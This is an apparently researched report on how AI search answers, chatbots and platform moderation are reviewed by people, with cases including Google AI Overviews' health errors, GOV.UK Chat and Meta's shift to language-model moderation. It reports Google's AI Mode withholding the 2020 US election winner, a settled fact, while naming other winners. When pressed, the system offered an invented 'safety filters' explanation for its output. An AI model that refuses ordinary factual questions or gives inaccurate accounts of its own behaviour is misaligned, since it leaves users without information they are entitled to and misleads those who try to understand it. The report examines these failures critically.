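Correcting an answer after a complaint can't help people who have already read it, and this was still a problem in July 2026. *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Overviews prominently displayed details of the suicide of a British television presenter's brother in searches about his death that week. The problem was the prominence of these details rather than their accuracy.

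### The Guardian's health reports, 2026

The Guardian published its first investigation of health answers in Google's AI Overviews on 2 January 2026, after charities and health professionals raised concerns, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*. One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) explains that doctors normally recommend the opposite, and that specialists feared following the Overview could make patients more likely to die.

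Another answer listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. By 11 January, nine days after the first report, Overviews no longer appeared for two searches about those ranges. Google left other answers about cancer and mental health in place. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Google told the Guardian these answers linked to well-known and reputable sources.

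Google's clinicians reviewed the reported examples and found that in many cases the information "was not inaccurate" and that good websites supported it, according to a spokesperson quoted in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, objected that the Overviews didn't warn that someone with serious liver disease can have normal test results. The clinicians and the charity could both be right, because a correct range from a reputable page can still falsely reassure someone who is ill. Reviewers who ask only whether a statement is accurate and has a source will approve many answers of this kind.

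Later reports suggest that removing the two liver answers did little for other health searches. In February 2026, another Guardian investigation found that safety warnings appeared only after users pressed "Show more", and then at the end, in smaller and paler type. According to HotNews.ro's *Google, acuzat că pune utilizatorii în pericol*, Google did not deny this but said that Overviews often mention seeking medical help in the summary itself. The mental health charity Mind ran a 20-minute test that month, and The News International's *Google AI Overviews and mental health* reports that its experts found harmful inaccuracies within minutes, including the claim that starvation is healthy. The experts were looking for problems, so the test doesn't measure how common these are, but it does suggest that people who know the subject can find them with little effort.

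Ten months after the removals, the liver charity, now called Liver UK, was still campaigning with other health charities, asking the British government for safety standards and monitoring of how AI health information affects patients. Liver UK (2026) also wants AI companies to work with regulators and the health system, which would give charities a way to raise problems before a newspaper reports them.

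### Why a removed answer can come back

The Guardian also tried rewording the liver questions. "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" no longer produced an Overview, but "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the abbreviation for liver function test, did. Google said it was reviewing these examples. Several hours after the Guardian's article appeared, the reworded searches had lost their Overviews too, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*. Users could still get an AI answer with one more click, because Google offered to run the searches in AI Mode.

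Google hasn't explained how it blocks a query. The simplest way would be a list of forbidden searches. The Guardian's first query and "lft reference range" share only the word "range", so a list that contained only one of them wouldn't block the other.

Software can also compare the meanings of queries. A model converts each query into a set of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and the system withholds answers to queries whose numbers are close enough to those of the reported one. If engineers require too close a match, rewordings get through, but if they accept too loose a match, the system also blocks queries such as "what happens in a liver blood test", which may have a good answer.

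Both methods act on the question rather than the faulty answer, so someone who asks "my ALT is 45, should I worry?" (ALT is an enzyme that liver tests measure) might still get the same bare range inside a longer reply. Hebditch made a broader complaint, saying that Google could shut off a single result without "tackling the bigger issue of AI Overviews for health".

The Guardian checked two alternative phrases, and nobody appears to have published a systematic test. A good test would search dozens of wordings of each affected query, several times each, before and after the Overview was removed. Repeated searches are needed because Overviews also appear and disappear for no visible reason. When Xu and colleagues repeated searches on a later day, about 4% of the pairs had an Overview on only one of the two days. If Overviews appeared on 13.7% of those searches, as they did in the full sample,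 then roughly one Overview in seven had disappeared by the second search. A single missing Overview is therefore poor evidence of a removal, although trending searches probably change faster than medical ones.

The evidence on the two liver queries is better. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) describes a separate check on 13 January, two days after the Guardian's report, when both queries still had no Overview.

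### When a company withholds a whole topic

Broad blocks are much harder to get around by rewording a question. The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft (rightly) lack confidence in their AI chatbots* reports that in June 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot gave no election results for any country. Microsoft's Copilot also declined to name the winner of the 2020 US election. PJ Media's *Google and Microsoft Chatbots Can't Answer 'Who Won the 2020 Election?'* (2024), a partisan site's summary of a WIRED report, says that WIRED's reporters still got no answer from either chatbot when they asked whether Joe Biden had won instead of who had won. The block also covered past elections, including ones that are no longer seriously disputed.

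In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found signs of a similar block on Covid. They ran the same 12,000 real user queries on Google in 2024 and 2025, collecting 2.8 million AI and ordinary results across 243 countries. Because the queries were the same, changes in users' habits couldn't explain changes in how often AI answers appeared.

In 2024, only 1% of Covid queries produced an AI answer, compared with 51% of health queries in the seven countries that had the feature. That gap is hard to explain unless Google was deliberately holding back answers about Covid. In 2025, the Covid figure was over 66%, compared with 58% for health queries worldwide, so whatever had held the answers back was gone. Google doesn't appear to have announced the change, and the public would have had little chance of noticing it without a study like this one.

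Aral and colleagues link the change to politics. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an order ending federal efforts against online misinformation, and they write that Covid answers jumped "almost overnight". Two rounds of searches a year apart can't show that. The order also covered only the government's actions and didn't require Google to answer anything. Google may have decided that Covid information had settled down, or that its newer models could handle it. Shopping answers also rose 222% from a low base, though the increase for Covid was much larger.

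The new Covid answers also showed references less often than answers on other subjects (50% compared with 92%), so half of them gave readers no cited page to check. Links aren't a complete safeguard, since an earlier experiment by the same researchers found that links increased people's trust even when the links were wrong.

Google also withholds answers by country. AI Overviews reached 229 countries in 2025, up from 7 the year before. In most of them, between 55% and 70% of test queries produced an AI Overview, but only 7.4% did in Iceland and 8.3% in Somalia, and none did in Turkey or Cuba. In 2025, country explained more of the variation in whether an answer appeared than the query's topic or style did. A test from one country may therefore miss a block that applies in another.

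Withholding AI answers unevenly can look like bias. In autumn 2025, reporters found that Google gave no AI Overview for "is trump in cognitive decline" but gave one for the same question about Biden. *Google AI Overview appears to block results on searches* reports that Lubin also tried a question about Trump and dementia that The Verge had found blocked, and the notice of the block no longer appeared. Google said that its systems decide automatically where an AI response would be useful and are "not always 100 percent consistent". The results also varied with the illness. NDTV Profit's *Google Restricts AI Queries Linking Trump With Dementia* reports that a question about Biden and dementia produced no Overview, while one about Biden and Alzheimer's did. These results fit a clumsy filter at least as well as a political decision, but outsiders can't tell which it was.

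### The 2020 election, October 2026

Google corrected its most politically awkward failure in less than a day. At 11:31 p.m. Eastern time on 27 October 2026, a week before the US midterm elections, a Bluesky user posted a screenshot in which AI Mode didn't say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election. Minutes later, the same user posted another in which it didn't say who had won the 2020 presidential election. Google replied publicly soon after 1 p.m. the next day. By 6:35 p.m., about 19 hours after the first screenshot, AI Mode was again naming Biden as the winner, according to *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026).

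During those hours, AI Mode sent people who asked about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission's results, but named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024. According to Google's explanation, quoted by Bickerton (2026) in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, the company checks AI Mode's election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent contests and against historical records for older ones, and there was "a technical gap with 2020". The 2022 Senate races had the same problem. Murkowski last ran in 2022, which may explain the first screenshot.

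Molloy's best guess is that the checking step broke and that AI Mode fell back on official links when it couldn't verify an answer. This seems plausible but doesn't explain everything. Ars Technica reporters got direct answers when they connected through Canada and Taiwan. IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'* reports that the reporters also sometimes got the right answer by repeating the question, and got only links for 2012 and 2024. But Molloy got an answer for 2024 every time.

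When the reporters pressed it, AI Mode produced a different explanation, about "safety filters" for sensitive election topics. That explanation is weak evidence of the actual cause, because a language model can write a plausible reason for its output without a record of the real one. IBTimes UK found no evidence of political interference.

TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app was naming Biden all along, so the company had a working answer in one product while another withheld it. AI Mode hadn't said anything false about 2020, and anyone who followed its links could find the result. But by naming the winners in 2016 and 2024 and leaving out 2020, it made a settled result look doubtful, and Trump has disputed that result for years.

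### Should answers stop during breaking news?

Alex Mahadevan, director of the Poynter Institute's media literacy programme MediaWise, told Bansal that Google could switch off AI Overviews for volatile breaking-news queries. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the answers are wrong and how much harm they do. If a third of the Overviews about a breaking story are wrong, switching them off removes two right answers for every wrong one, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. At the 9% error rate in Oumi's benchmark test, a wrong answer would have to do about ten times as much harm as a right one does good. The real thresholds are lower, because users would still have the ordinary links and would lose only part of the benefit of a right answer.

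Naming an innocent person as a murder suspect easily meets either threshold. In the first hours after a shooting, there may be no reliable answer to give, and a list of news reports lets readers see which outlet said what, and when. The case for withholding an answer has also grown stronger as chatbots have come to answer more often. Bansal reports that their likelihood of repeating false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, said that models were drawing on unreliable online material instead of declining to answer questions about sensitive topics.

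If one company withholds AI answers, people won't necessarily stop using them. On election day in 2024, *Perplexity bets big on AI search during the election* (Goldman, 2024) described Perplexity pushing ahead with AI search while Google and OpenAI held back. Some users will presumably go wherever they can get an answer, and the more cautious company can't control the quality of that answer.

The election case is a good argument against blocking by subject, but not against a pause for breaking news, because the 2020 result was nearly six years old. "Who won the 2020 election?" and "who is winning tonight?" are both election questions, but only the second has an answer that could change within the hour. A sensible block would cover the second and expire once officials had certified the result. Gemini's 2024 block had no such limit, so it covered a result that Congress had certified more than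 three years earlier.

Mahadevan also proposed that Google require several highly reliable sources to agree, and attach a source and a visible timestamp to each claim. The agreement rule would have handled the two cases better than blocking whole subjects. It would have withheld the suspect's name while reliable outlets disagreed or said nothing, but allowed Biden's name immediately. The rule can still fail if every outlet repeats the same mistaken police statement.

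It can also fail if the software that compares the sources breaks, which may be roughly what happened to AI Mode. Falling back on links is reasonable when the check breaks and the facts are uncertain. For settled facts, Google could instead show a stored answer that a person has already approved. One person could check the winners of all 60 US presidential elections so far in an afternoon.

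## Where does human review before publication still work?

Google has already published health answers that people approved in advance, and health is a harder subject than election winners. In February 2015, it began showing Americans who searched for a common illness a panel on its symptoms and treatments, how common it was and whether it was contagious. Everyone who searched for "pink eye" got the same facts, so doctors could check them before publication.

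### Eleven doctors for each fact

MedCity News' *Sources behind Google's health information effort* (2015) quotes Google as saying that algorithms collected information from high-quality health sites, and teams of doctors then reviewed and refined it. Google's *A remedy for your health-related questions* adds that doctors at Google and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, checked the facts.

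An average of 11.1 doctors reviewed each fact, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Google changes health search rules*. Google also asked Mayo whether it was "missing anything along the way". That was a good use of doctors, since automated checkers tend to miss omissions.

Google doesn't appear to have published how long the reviews took, how many errors the doctors found or how often they reviewed a panel again. The project covered about 400 of the most commonly searched ailments. If each doctor spent an hour on each panel, the project would have taken about 4,400 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work for one person, which Google could easily afford.

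The total stays small because the list of common illnesses is short. But 400 drugs can form 79,800 pairs, and one doctor would need more than 400 years to review an answer about each pair to the same standard. Even for a single pair, such as ibuprofen and lisinopril, the right answer depends on how well the reader's kidneys work.

Google acknowledged in 2015 that cases vary and there would be exceptions. A panel on high blood pressure can list the usual treatments, but it can't cover which painkiller a particular patient should take. Google now often generates answers to that kind of question. Its clinicians reviewed the Overviews about liver tests only after the Guardian reported on them.

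### What review costs per reader

News organisations that summarise their own articles have even better conditions for review. The editor who has just worked on an article knows what it says, and thousands of people may read the same summary. (Apple's notification summaries had neither advantage, since each phone made its own and no BBC editor saw them.)

The conditions don't guarantee a good summary. Bloomberg had to issue corrections when it tried AI summaries (Wiggers, 2025, *Wikipedia pauses AI-generated summaries pilot after editors protest*). Corrections alone don't show whether an editor missed the mistakes or never read those summaries. Little seems to be public about how many summaries newsroom editors reject or how long they spend on each.

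It is easier to work out whether such checks are affordable. The wages and times in this table are assumptions, including the 10 minutes allowed for each check.

| Text | Who checks it | Cost of checking | Times read | Cost per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | One editor at $40 an hour | $6.67 | 100,000 | 0.007 cents |
| The same summary, rechecked after five updates to the article | One editor at $40 an hour | $40 | 100,000 | 0.04 cents |
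| Health panel | Eleven doctors at $100 an hour | $183 | 100,000 | 0.18 cents |
| AI search answer | One rater at $15 an hour | $2.50 | 1 | $2.50 |

In this comparison, the cost of review per reader depends far more on the number of readers than on the reviewer's wage. Having eleven doctors review a panel that 100,000 people see costs less than a fifth of a cent per reader, while having one low-paid rater review an answer that only one person sees costs over 1,300 times as much per reader.

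Google's search revenue gives a rough idea of how many readers an answer needs to justify the cost of review. That revenue averages around 5 cents per search, or somewhat less if searches have grown since January 2025, so a $2.50 check would use up the revenue from 50 searches. To keep the cost of review to 1% of revenue, Google would need about 5,000 people to see each approved answer before it went out of date. An answer that stays correct for a month needs about 170 readers a day, which many health questions probably get. An answer about a match in progress might need 5,000 readers in a few minutes.

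### Wikipedia's volunteers

Wikipedia doesn't pay its editors, but their time is limited too. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the encyclopedia, planned a two-week trial of machine-written summaries at the top of selected articles. Aya, a language model from the company Cohere, wrote the summaries, and each carried a yellow "unverified" label, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia pulls plug on AI summaries after editors revolt* (2025). Readers had to click to open a summary.

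Editors objected almost at once, and the foundation paused the experiment. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one editor who predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers". The foundation's project page, MediaWiki's *Simple Article Summaries*, says that this stage only displayed the summaries and that a later experiment would study ways of editing them. Volunteers can normally correct what they find on Wikipedia, but the trial would apparently have placed summaries they couldn't correct above the articles.

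Letting editors approve the summaries first would have answered part of the objection, but at ten minutes each, reviewing summaries for English Wikipedia's roughly 7 million articles would have taken about 1.2 million hours. Many of those articles have few readers, and a summary needs another review whenever its article changes in substance. The foundation could have limited the summaries to a few thousand popular articles, but volunteers would still have spent time checking machine text instead of improving the articles.

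In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors went further and extended their ban on generating new articles from scratch to cover generated content in existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors joined the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the new guideline. *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (Boing Boing, 2026) lists two exceptions, for translating articles and for basic copyedits to an editor's own writing.

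An editor can accept those copyedits only after reviewing them, and only if the model has added no content of its own. This is among the easiest kinds of review because the reviewer wrote the original sentence, knows what it was supposed to mean and can compare the two versions in seconds.

Workload was one reason for the ban. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the complaint that more and more administrative reports concerned language models and "editors were being overwhelmed". The ban doesn't remove that work, because Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and volunteers have to find violations afterwards. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes the checks at Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new editors. During 2025 its staff spot-checked newcomers' work, mainly to confirm that the citations were real, and noticed bold words and bulleted lists in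 odd places. Someone who removes the odd formatting will be harder to catch, and a real citation may still not support the sentence it follows.

### A supervisor for every answer

At Citizens Advice, a network of British charities that help people with problems such as debt and benefits, supervisors have checked AI-generated answers one at a time before advisers use them. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the tool, called Caddy. An adviser enters a question about a client's case. Caddy searches GOV.UK, the British government's website, and Citizens Advice's guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any comments and approves or rejects it. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client. If the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser sees only the comments, according to *Introducing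 Caddy*, the tool's documentation.

The British government helped to build Caddy and published early results from a randomised trial of the tool in *Caddy*. Supervisors approved 80% of the answers without changes. An answer took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check, compared with the ten minutes that Stanford Law School gives for the old method. Advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem as those without it.

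The 80% is the share of answers that supervisors approved, though Stanford Law School treats it as the share that were correct. Supervisors may have approved some fluent mistakes and changed some answers that were already correct. The charity could check for these errors by having a second supervisor judge a sample of the answers without seeing the first verdict.

Each of these answers serves one client, so review costs as much per reader as it would for a one-off search answer. It is affordable here because supervisors were already answering advisers' questions by hand, and reading a draft is faster. A search company that reviewed its answers would be adding work that nobody does now. The advisers' clients were also used to waiting while the adviser asked a supervisor.

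Letters allow even more time for review. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, used AI to draft more than 500 letters confirming the advice clients had received. Its *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that over 45% were ready to send unchanged and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. The letters were supposed to reflect the adviser's conversation with the client, so an adviser who had taken part in it could check the draft against memory and notes.

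Even with these advantages, supervisors became a bottleneck at Citizens Advice. The charity at first required a supervisor to review every response. Some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the charity began to consider this for experienced staff. By 2026 Caddy had spread from six local offices to more than 40, and the government's *Building better frontline services* now describes it as sending responses for human checks "when needed". That could be loose wording, but it may also mean that the charity stopped reviewing every response as the tool spread.

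### Approved sources, unchecked wording

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the British government's phone app, answers the public using only official guidance, which came to about 80,000 pages when the chatbot launched in May 2026. Officials write and publish those pages, but nobody approves the answers that the model makes from them. Under the heading for human review in *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official record of the pilot version, the technology department (DSIT) explains that users can see which pages informed the answer and should check them. Another language model screens each answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees it.

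People do assess the chatbot by sampling its answers. It ran in two public pilots, and the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers that the team reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools shared the scoring and counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content. Many of the failures were answers that covered only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope, so some users got no answer.

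The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who can't afford an adviser, ran its own smaller test in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot answered well when asked whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when LITRG asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due. British tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe substantial tax.

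Another question was whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, a heating subsidy for older people. The chatbot began with a confident no, which is right only if the pension and any other taxable income total £35,000 or less. It then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence could have reached the wrong conclusion. The missing condition about kidneys is the same sort of mistake. LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90%, though on a small set of tax questions.

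A tax specialist reading these answers before publication would probably have caught both problems, and at the start there were few enough answers to review this way. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after a quiet release in March, or about 300 a day. If each answer took ten minutes to check, seven people working eight-hour shifts could have checked them all, with a few more to cover nights.

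The wait for review would have been harder to accept. The chatbot takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and people in the pilot were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. The team is considering showing the start of an answer before the model has finished writing it, although that would mean redesigning some of the safety checks. Staffing would also become a problem if the chatbot took over much of the government's helpline work, since the helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day. Reviewing that many answers would take about 2,100 people.

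### When the source changes

Approving only the sources makes updating much faster. GOV.UK sends a page to the chatbot's search index whenever somebody publishes or changes it. If ministers raised the £35,000 limit, the chatbot could use the new figure almost immediately. An answer a person had approved in advance would keep the old figure until somebody found and rewrote it.

Citizens Advice will face this problem if it builds the bank of "100% accurate" answers it was planning in 2025. Its advisers could use these answers without waiting for a supervisor, and the charity might eventually offer them to the public. Software could record which pages each answer relies on and withdraw the answer when one of them changes. But correcting a spelling mistake on a popular page might cause the software to withdraw hundreds of sound answers, leaving supervisors with a queue of answers to recheck.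 If the software ignored small edits, it could miss a figure changing from £35,000 to £36,000.

An answer bank makes single mistakes easy to correct. A specialist who spotted the capital gains error could replace that answer and leave the rest alone. By contrast, the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that with so many topics, the team can't target fixes at specific queries, so every improvement has to work across the whole system. The team does score answers for completeness as well as grounding, which should help it notice missing conditions.

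Reviewers can also work on the web pages that other companies' models use as sources. Earlier in 2026, search engines and AI summaries gave British businesses wrong deadlines for value-added tax. HMRC, the tax authority, traced the error to one website that others had copied, according to Rees in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation*. HMRC is now planning a tool that would find false claims online, compare them with official guidance and draft a reply for an official to approve. Many people could read a single reply on a public forum, and it could improve many generated answers if search engines retrieve it. But the official would be approving only a source, and a model can still give a wrong answer from an approved source, as the answer about the house shows.

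## How do social platforms divide moderation between people and machines?

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube publish nearly every post as soon as a user uploads it. Software then makes most of the decisions to remove posts, and people make the rest. Software's share is growing quickly, especially at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and is handing much of its reviewers' work to language models.

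### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a woman uploads two photographs to a platform that gets a million posts a day. The first shows a bottle of prescription painkillers, with the caption "Forty of these left after my knee op. Any takers?" The second shows her returning the bottle to a pharmacist.

Software first compares the pictures with digital fingerprints of known illegal images and finds no match. A classifier then estimates how likely the post is to break each of the platform's rules. It gives the post a score of 0.78 for the rule against selling drugs.

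The platform immediately removes posts that score above 0.95 for this rule, leaves up those that score below 0.60, and sends the rest to a human queue. On a typical day, 3,000 posts score above 0.95, 12,000 fall in between, and 985,000 score below 0.60. If each check takes a minute, 25 people can clear the queue in an eight-hour shift, while reading every post would take more than 2,000 people.

Reviewers don't take the queue in order of arrival. Meta has said since 2020 that it ranks cases by how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A simple way to combine these is to multiply the classifier's score by a severity rating and by the number of views the post is still likely to get. (The severity ratings below are invented, as are the other numbers.)

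| Post | Score | Severity | Expected views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat that includes a home address | 0.60 | 100 | 3,000 | 180,000 |
| Insult aimed at a singer | 0.90 | 2 | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| The painkillers | 0.78 | 20 | 2,000 | 31,200 |

Reviewers see the threat first, even though the classifier is least sure about it. The painkiller post has to wait, and a post that few people are likely to see could wait a very long time.

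Other users can change the order of the queue. One of the woman's followers reports the post, which would have put it in the queue even if the classifier had passed it. Then a footballer shares it, and its expected views rise to 40,000. Its priority is now 624,000, so it goes to the front. The reviewer looks at the first photograph, reads the caption as an offer and removes the post.

The woman appeals, and a second reviewer looks at both photographs, sees that she was joking and restores the post. By then, most of the people who would have seen it have moved on.

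A quality team also checks random samples. The team finds that 40 of 1,000 posts the software removed by itself broke no rule, so the precision of those removals is 96%. Among 1,000 posts that scored below 0.60, it finds one that should have been removed. That suggests about 985 missed violations a day, but this estimate rests on one example, and the true number could easily be three times as high. Recall is therefore much harder to measure than precision.

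Engineers add all these labels to the classifier's training data, so the next version may give lower scores to jokes about leftover pills. If the woman hadn't appealed, they would have trained it on the first reviewer's mistake. Meta trained its newer moderation models partly on reviewers' decisions in past appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

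### What the platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish reports on their moderation figures twice a year. The reports for the second half of 2025 were the first that had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares those reports with an EU database in which platforms are supposed to record every restriction they impose.

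The table gives the platforms' own figures for their automated systems. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post up. The last two rows count actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and the two rows should match in each column.

| Second half of 2025 | Facebook | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube (excluding ads) |
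|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 96% | 97% | 97.6% | 86.4% |
| Recall | 52% | 73% | 93.8% | 0.15% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 91.8% | 98.9% |
| Actions in the platform's report | 171.8 million | 55.9 million | 258.7 million | 30.0 million |
| Actions in the EU database | 183.9 million | 53.1 million | 169.2 million | 0.17 million |

Taken literally, YouTube's recall for users' videos and comments means that its software finds about one violation in 670. The software's accuracy is still 98.9% because nearly all posts are harmless. If the three YouTube figures describe the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke a rule, and software that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for ads, so the tiny figure for videos and comments probably reflects an odd way of counting.

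By the same arithmetic, TikTok's three figures are consistent only if about 96% of the items were violations, a far higher share than among ordinary uploads. TikTok removed about 0.5% of the videos uploaded worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the same period, the same figure TikTok gave for recall. TikTok's recall figure therefore seems to be the share of the content it acted on that software handled alone, which leaves out violations nobody found. Facebook's recall of 52% may be so much lower only because Meta tried to count the violations it missed.

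TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). It said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the previous half-year were correct. If that rate held, its software wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in the first half of 2026. TikTok had claimed 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when it counted only 27.8 million removals (TikTok, 2025). Both numbers changed after the new template arrived, so the lower accuracy may not mean that TikTok's moderation got worse.

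TikTok and Meta have both reduced their number of human moderators. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its latest report, though it added 64 in the first half of 2026. Meta's number fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators for the second half of 2025.

These totals make it hard to tell whether any one language has enough reviewers. A moderator who knows three languages can appear three times in the language counts. Meta lists all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% work exclusively in it, and some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers also review posts from outside the EU. YouTube described its 6,024 moderators as "language-agnostic" without explaining what that meant.

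The law also requires platforms to report their software's accuracy by language. Facebook and Instagram did this for all 24 official EU languages, but TikTok and YouTube reported by country. An average for Belgium can't show whether the software is less accurate in Dutch than in French.

The EU database is also a poor guide to this division. Meta's reports describe extensive automation, but Meta marked no Facebook or Instagram entries in the database as fully automated. Someone who used only the database would conclude that a person took part in every decision on those platforms. YouTube's report includes about 176 actions for each YouTube action in the database.

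### What appeals can and can't reveal

TikTok restored nearly 8.4 million (4.8%) of the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. This includes all videos restored after another review, whether or not the user had appealed.

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how often a platform is wrong. If a platform makes 100,000 removals and 5,000 are mistakes, its error rate is 5%. But if 500 of the people it wronged appeal and win, while 1,000 people who did break the rules appeal and lose, a third of appeals succeed. The platform could lower that share by rejecting more valid appeals, and the share excludes people who don't know how to appeal.

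Users in the EU can also take a case to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026). The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied recorded 630 million restrictions in half a year. Only a tiny share of decisions reach an outside reviewer, and the people who bring those cases usually have a reason to persist.

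Meta publishes a more useful, worldwide estimate of its mistakes. It measures "enforcement precision", the percentage of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram (Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026).

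Meta points out that fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content were removed by mistake. But users post hundreds of billions of pieces each quarter, and one in 1,000 would be 100 million for every 100 billion posted. The 91% figure is lower than the 96% Facebook reported to the EU, but both can be right because the 91% covers all removals worldwide, while the 96% covers automated systems in Europe during an earlier period.

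Automation can also cause many mistakes at once, whereas a tired reviewer can only make mistakes in the cases they handle. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

### Meta's plan to replace human review

Meta first said in December 2025 that it planned to move to language models for moderation over the next few years and keep human expertise for the most sensitive and difficult cases. It had tested such models on spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities, and they did better than both its existing software and its reviewers.

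In its full announcement on 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would use "more advanced AI systems" across its apps and rely less on outside contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), these systems run on language models, and the contractors include Accenture.

An ordinary classifier learns each rule from thousands of labelled examples. A language model can also read the rule alongside the post, which should help when the rule changes or the post's meaning depends on context. It might well have connected the woman's caption with her second photograph.

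Meta gave several results from early tests:

- The new systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
- They found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports about impersonators of the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- They worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

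These are mostly areas where software has an advantage. An account takeover may involve a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looks harmless to a reviewer who sees only that change. The tests provide much less information about satire or political speech, where a reviewer has to work out what somebody meant.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company will move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently beaten its existing systems in all tests, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers. People will still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

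Regardless of accuracy, a good argument for the change is that fewer people will have to see violence and abuse if software can take over the repetitive review of such images. Moderators spend their days looking at this material, and former contractors in Kenya have described post-traumatic stress from work that paid $1.50 an hour, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*.

The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the plan. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues thought it could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

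### Half the queue, and soon nine-tenths of some of it

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta aimed to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Both heise and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarise the report, but The Decoder places the initial takeover in 2025. If that is right, Meta made much of the switch before announcing it.

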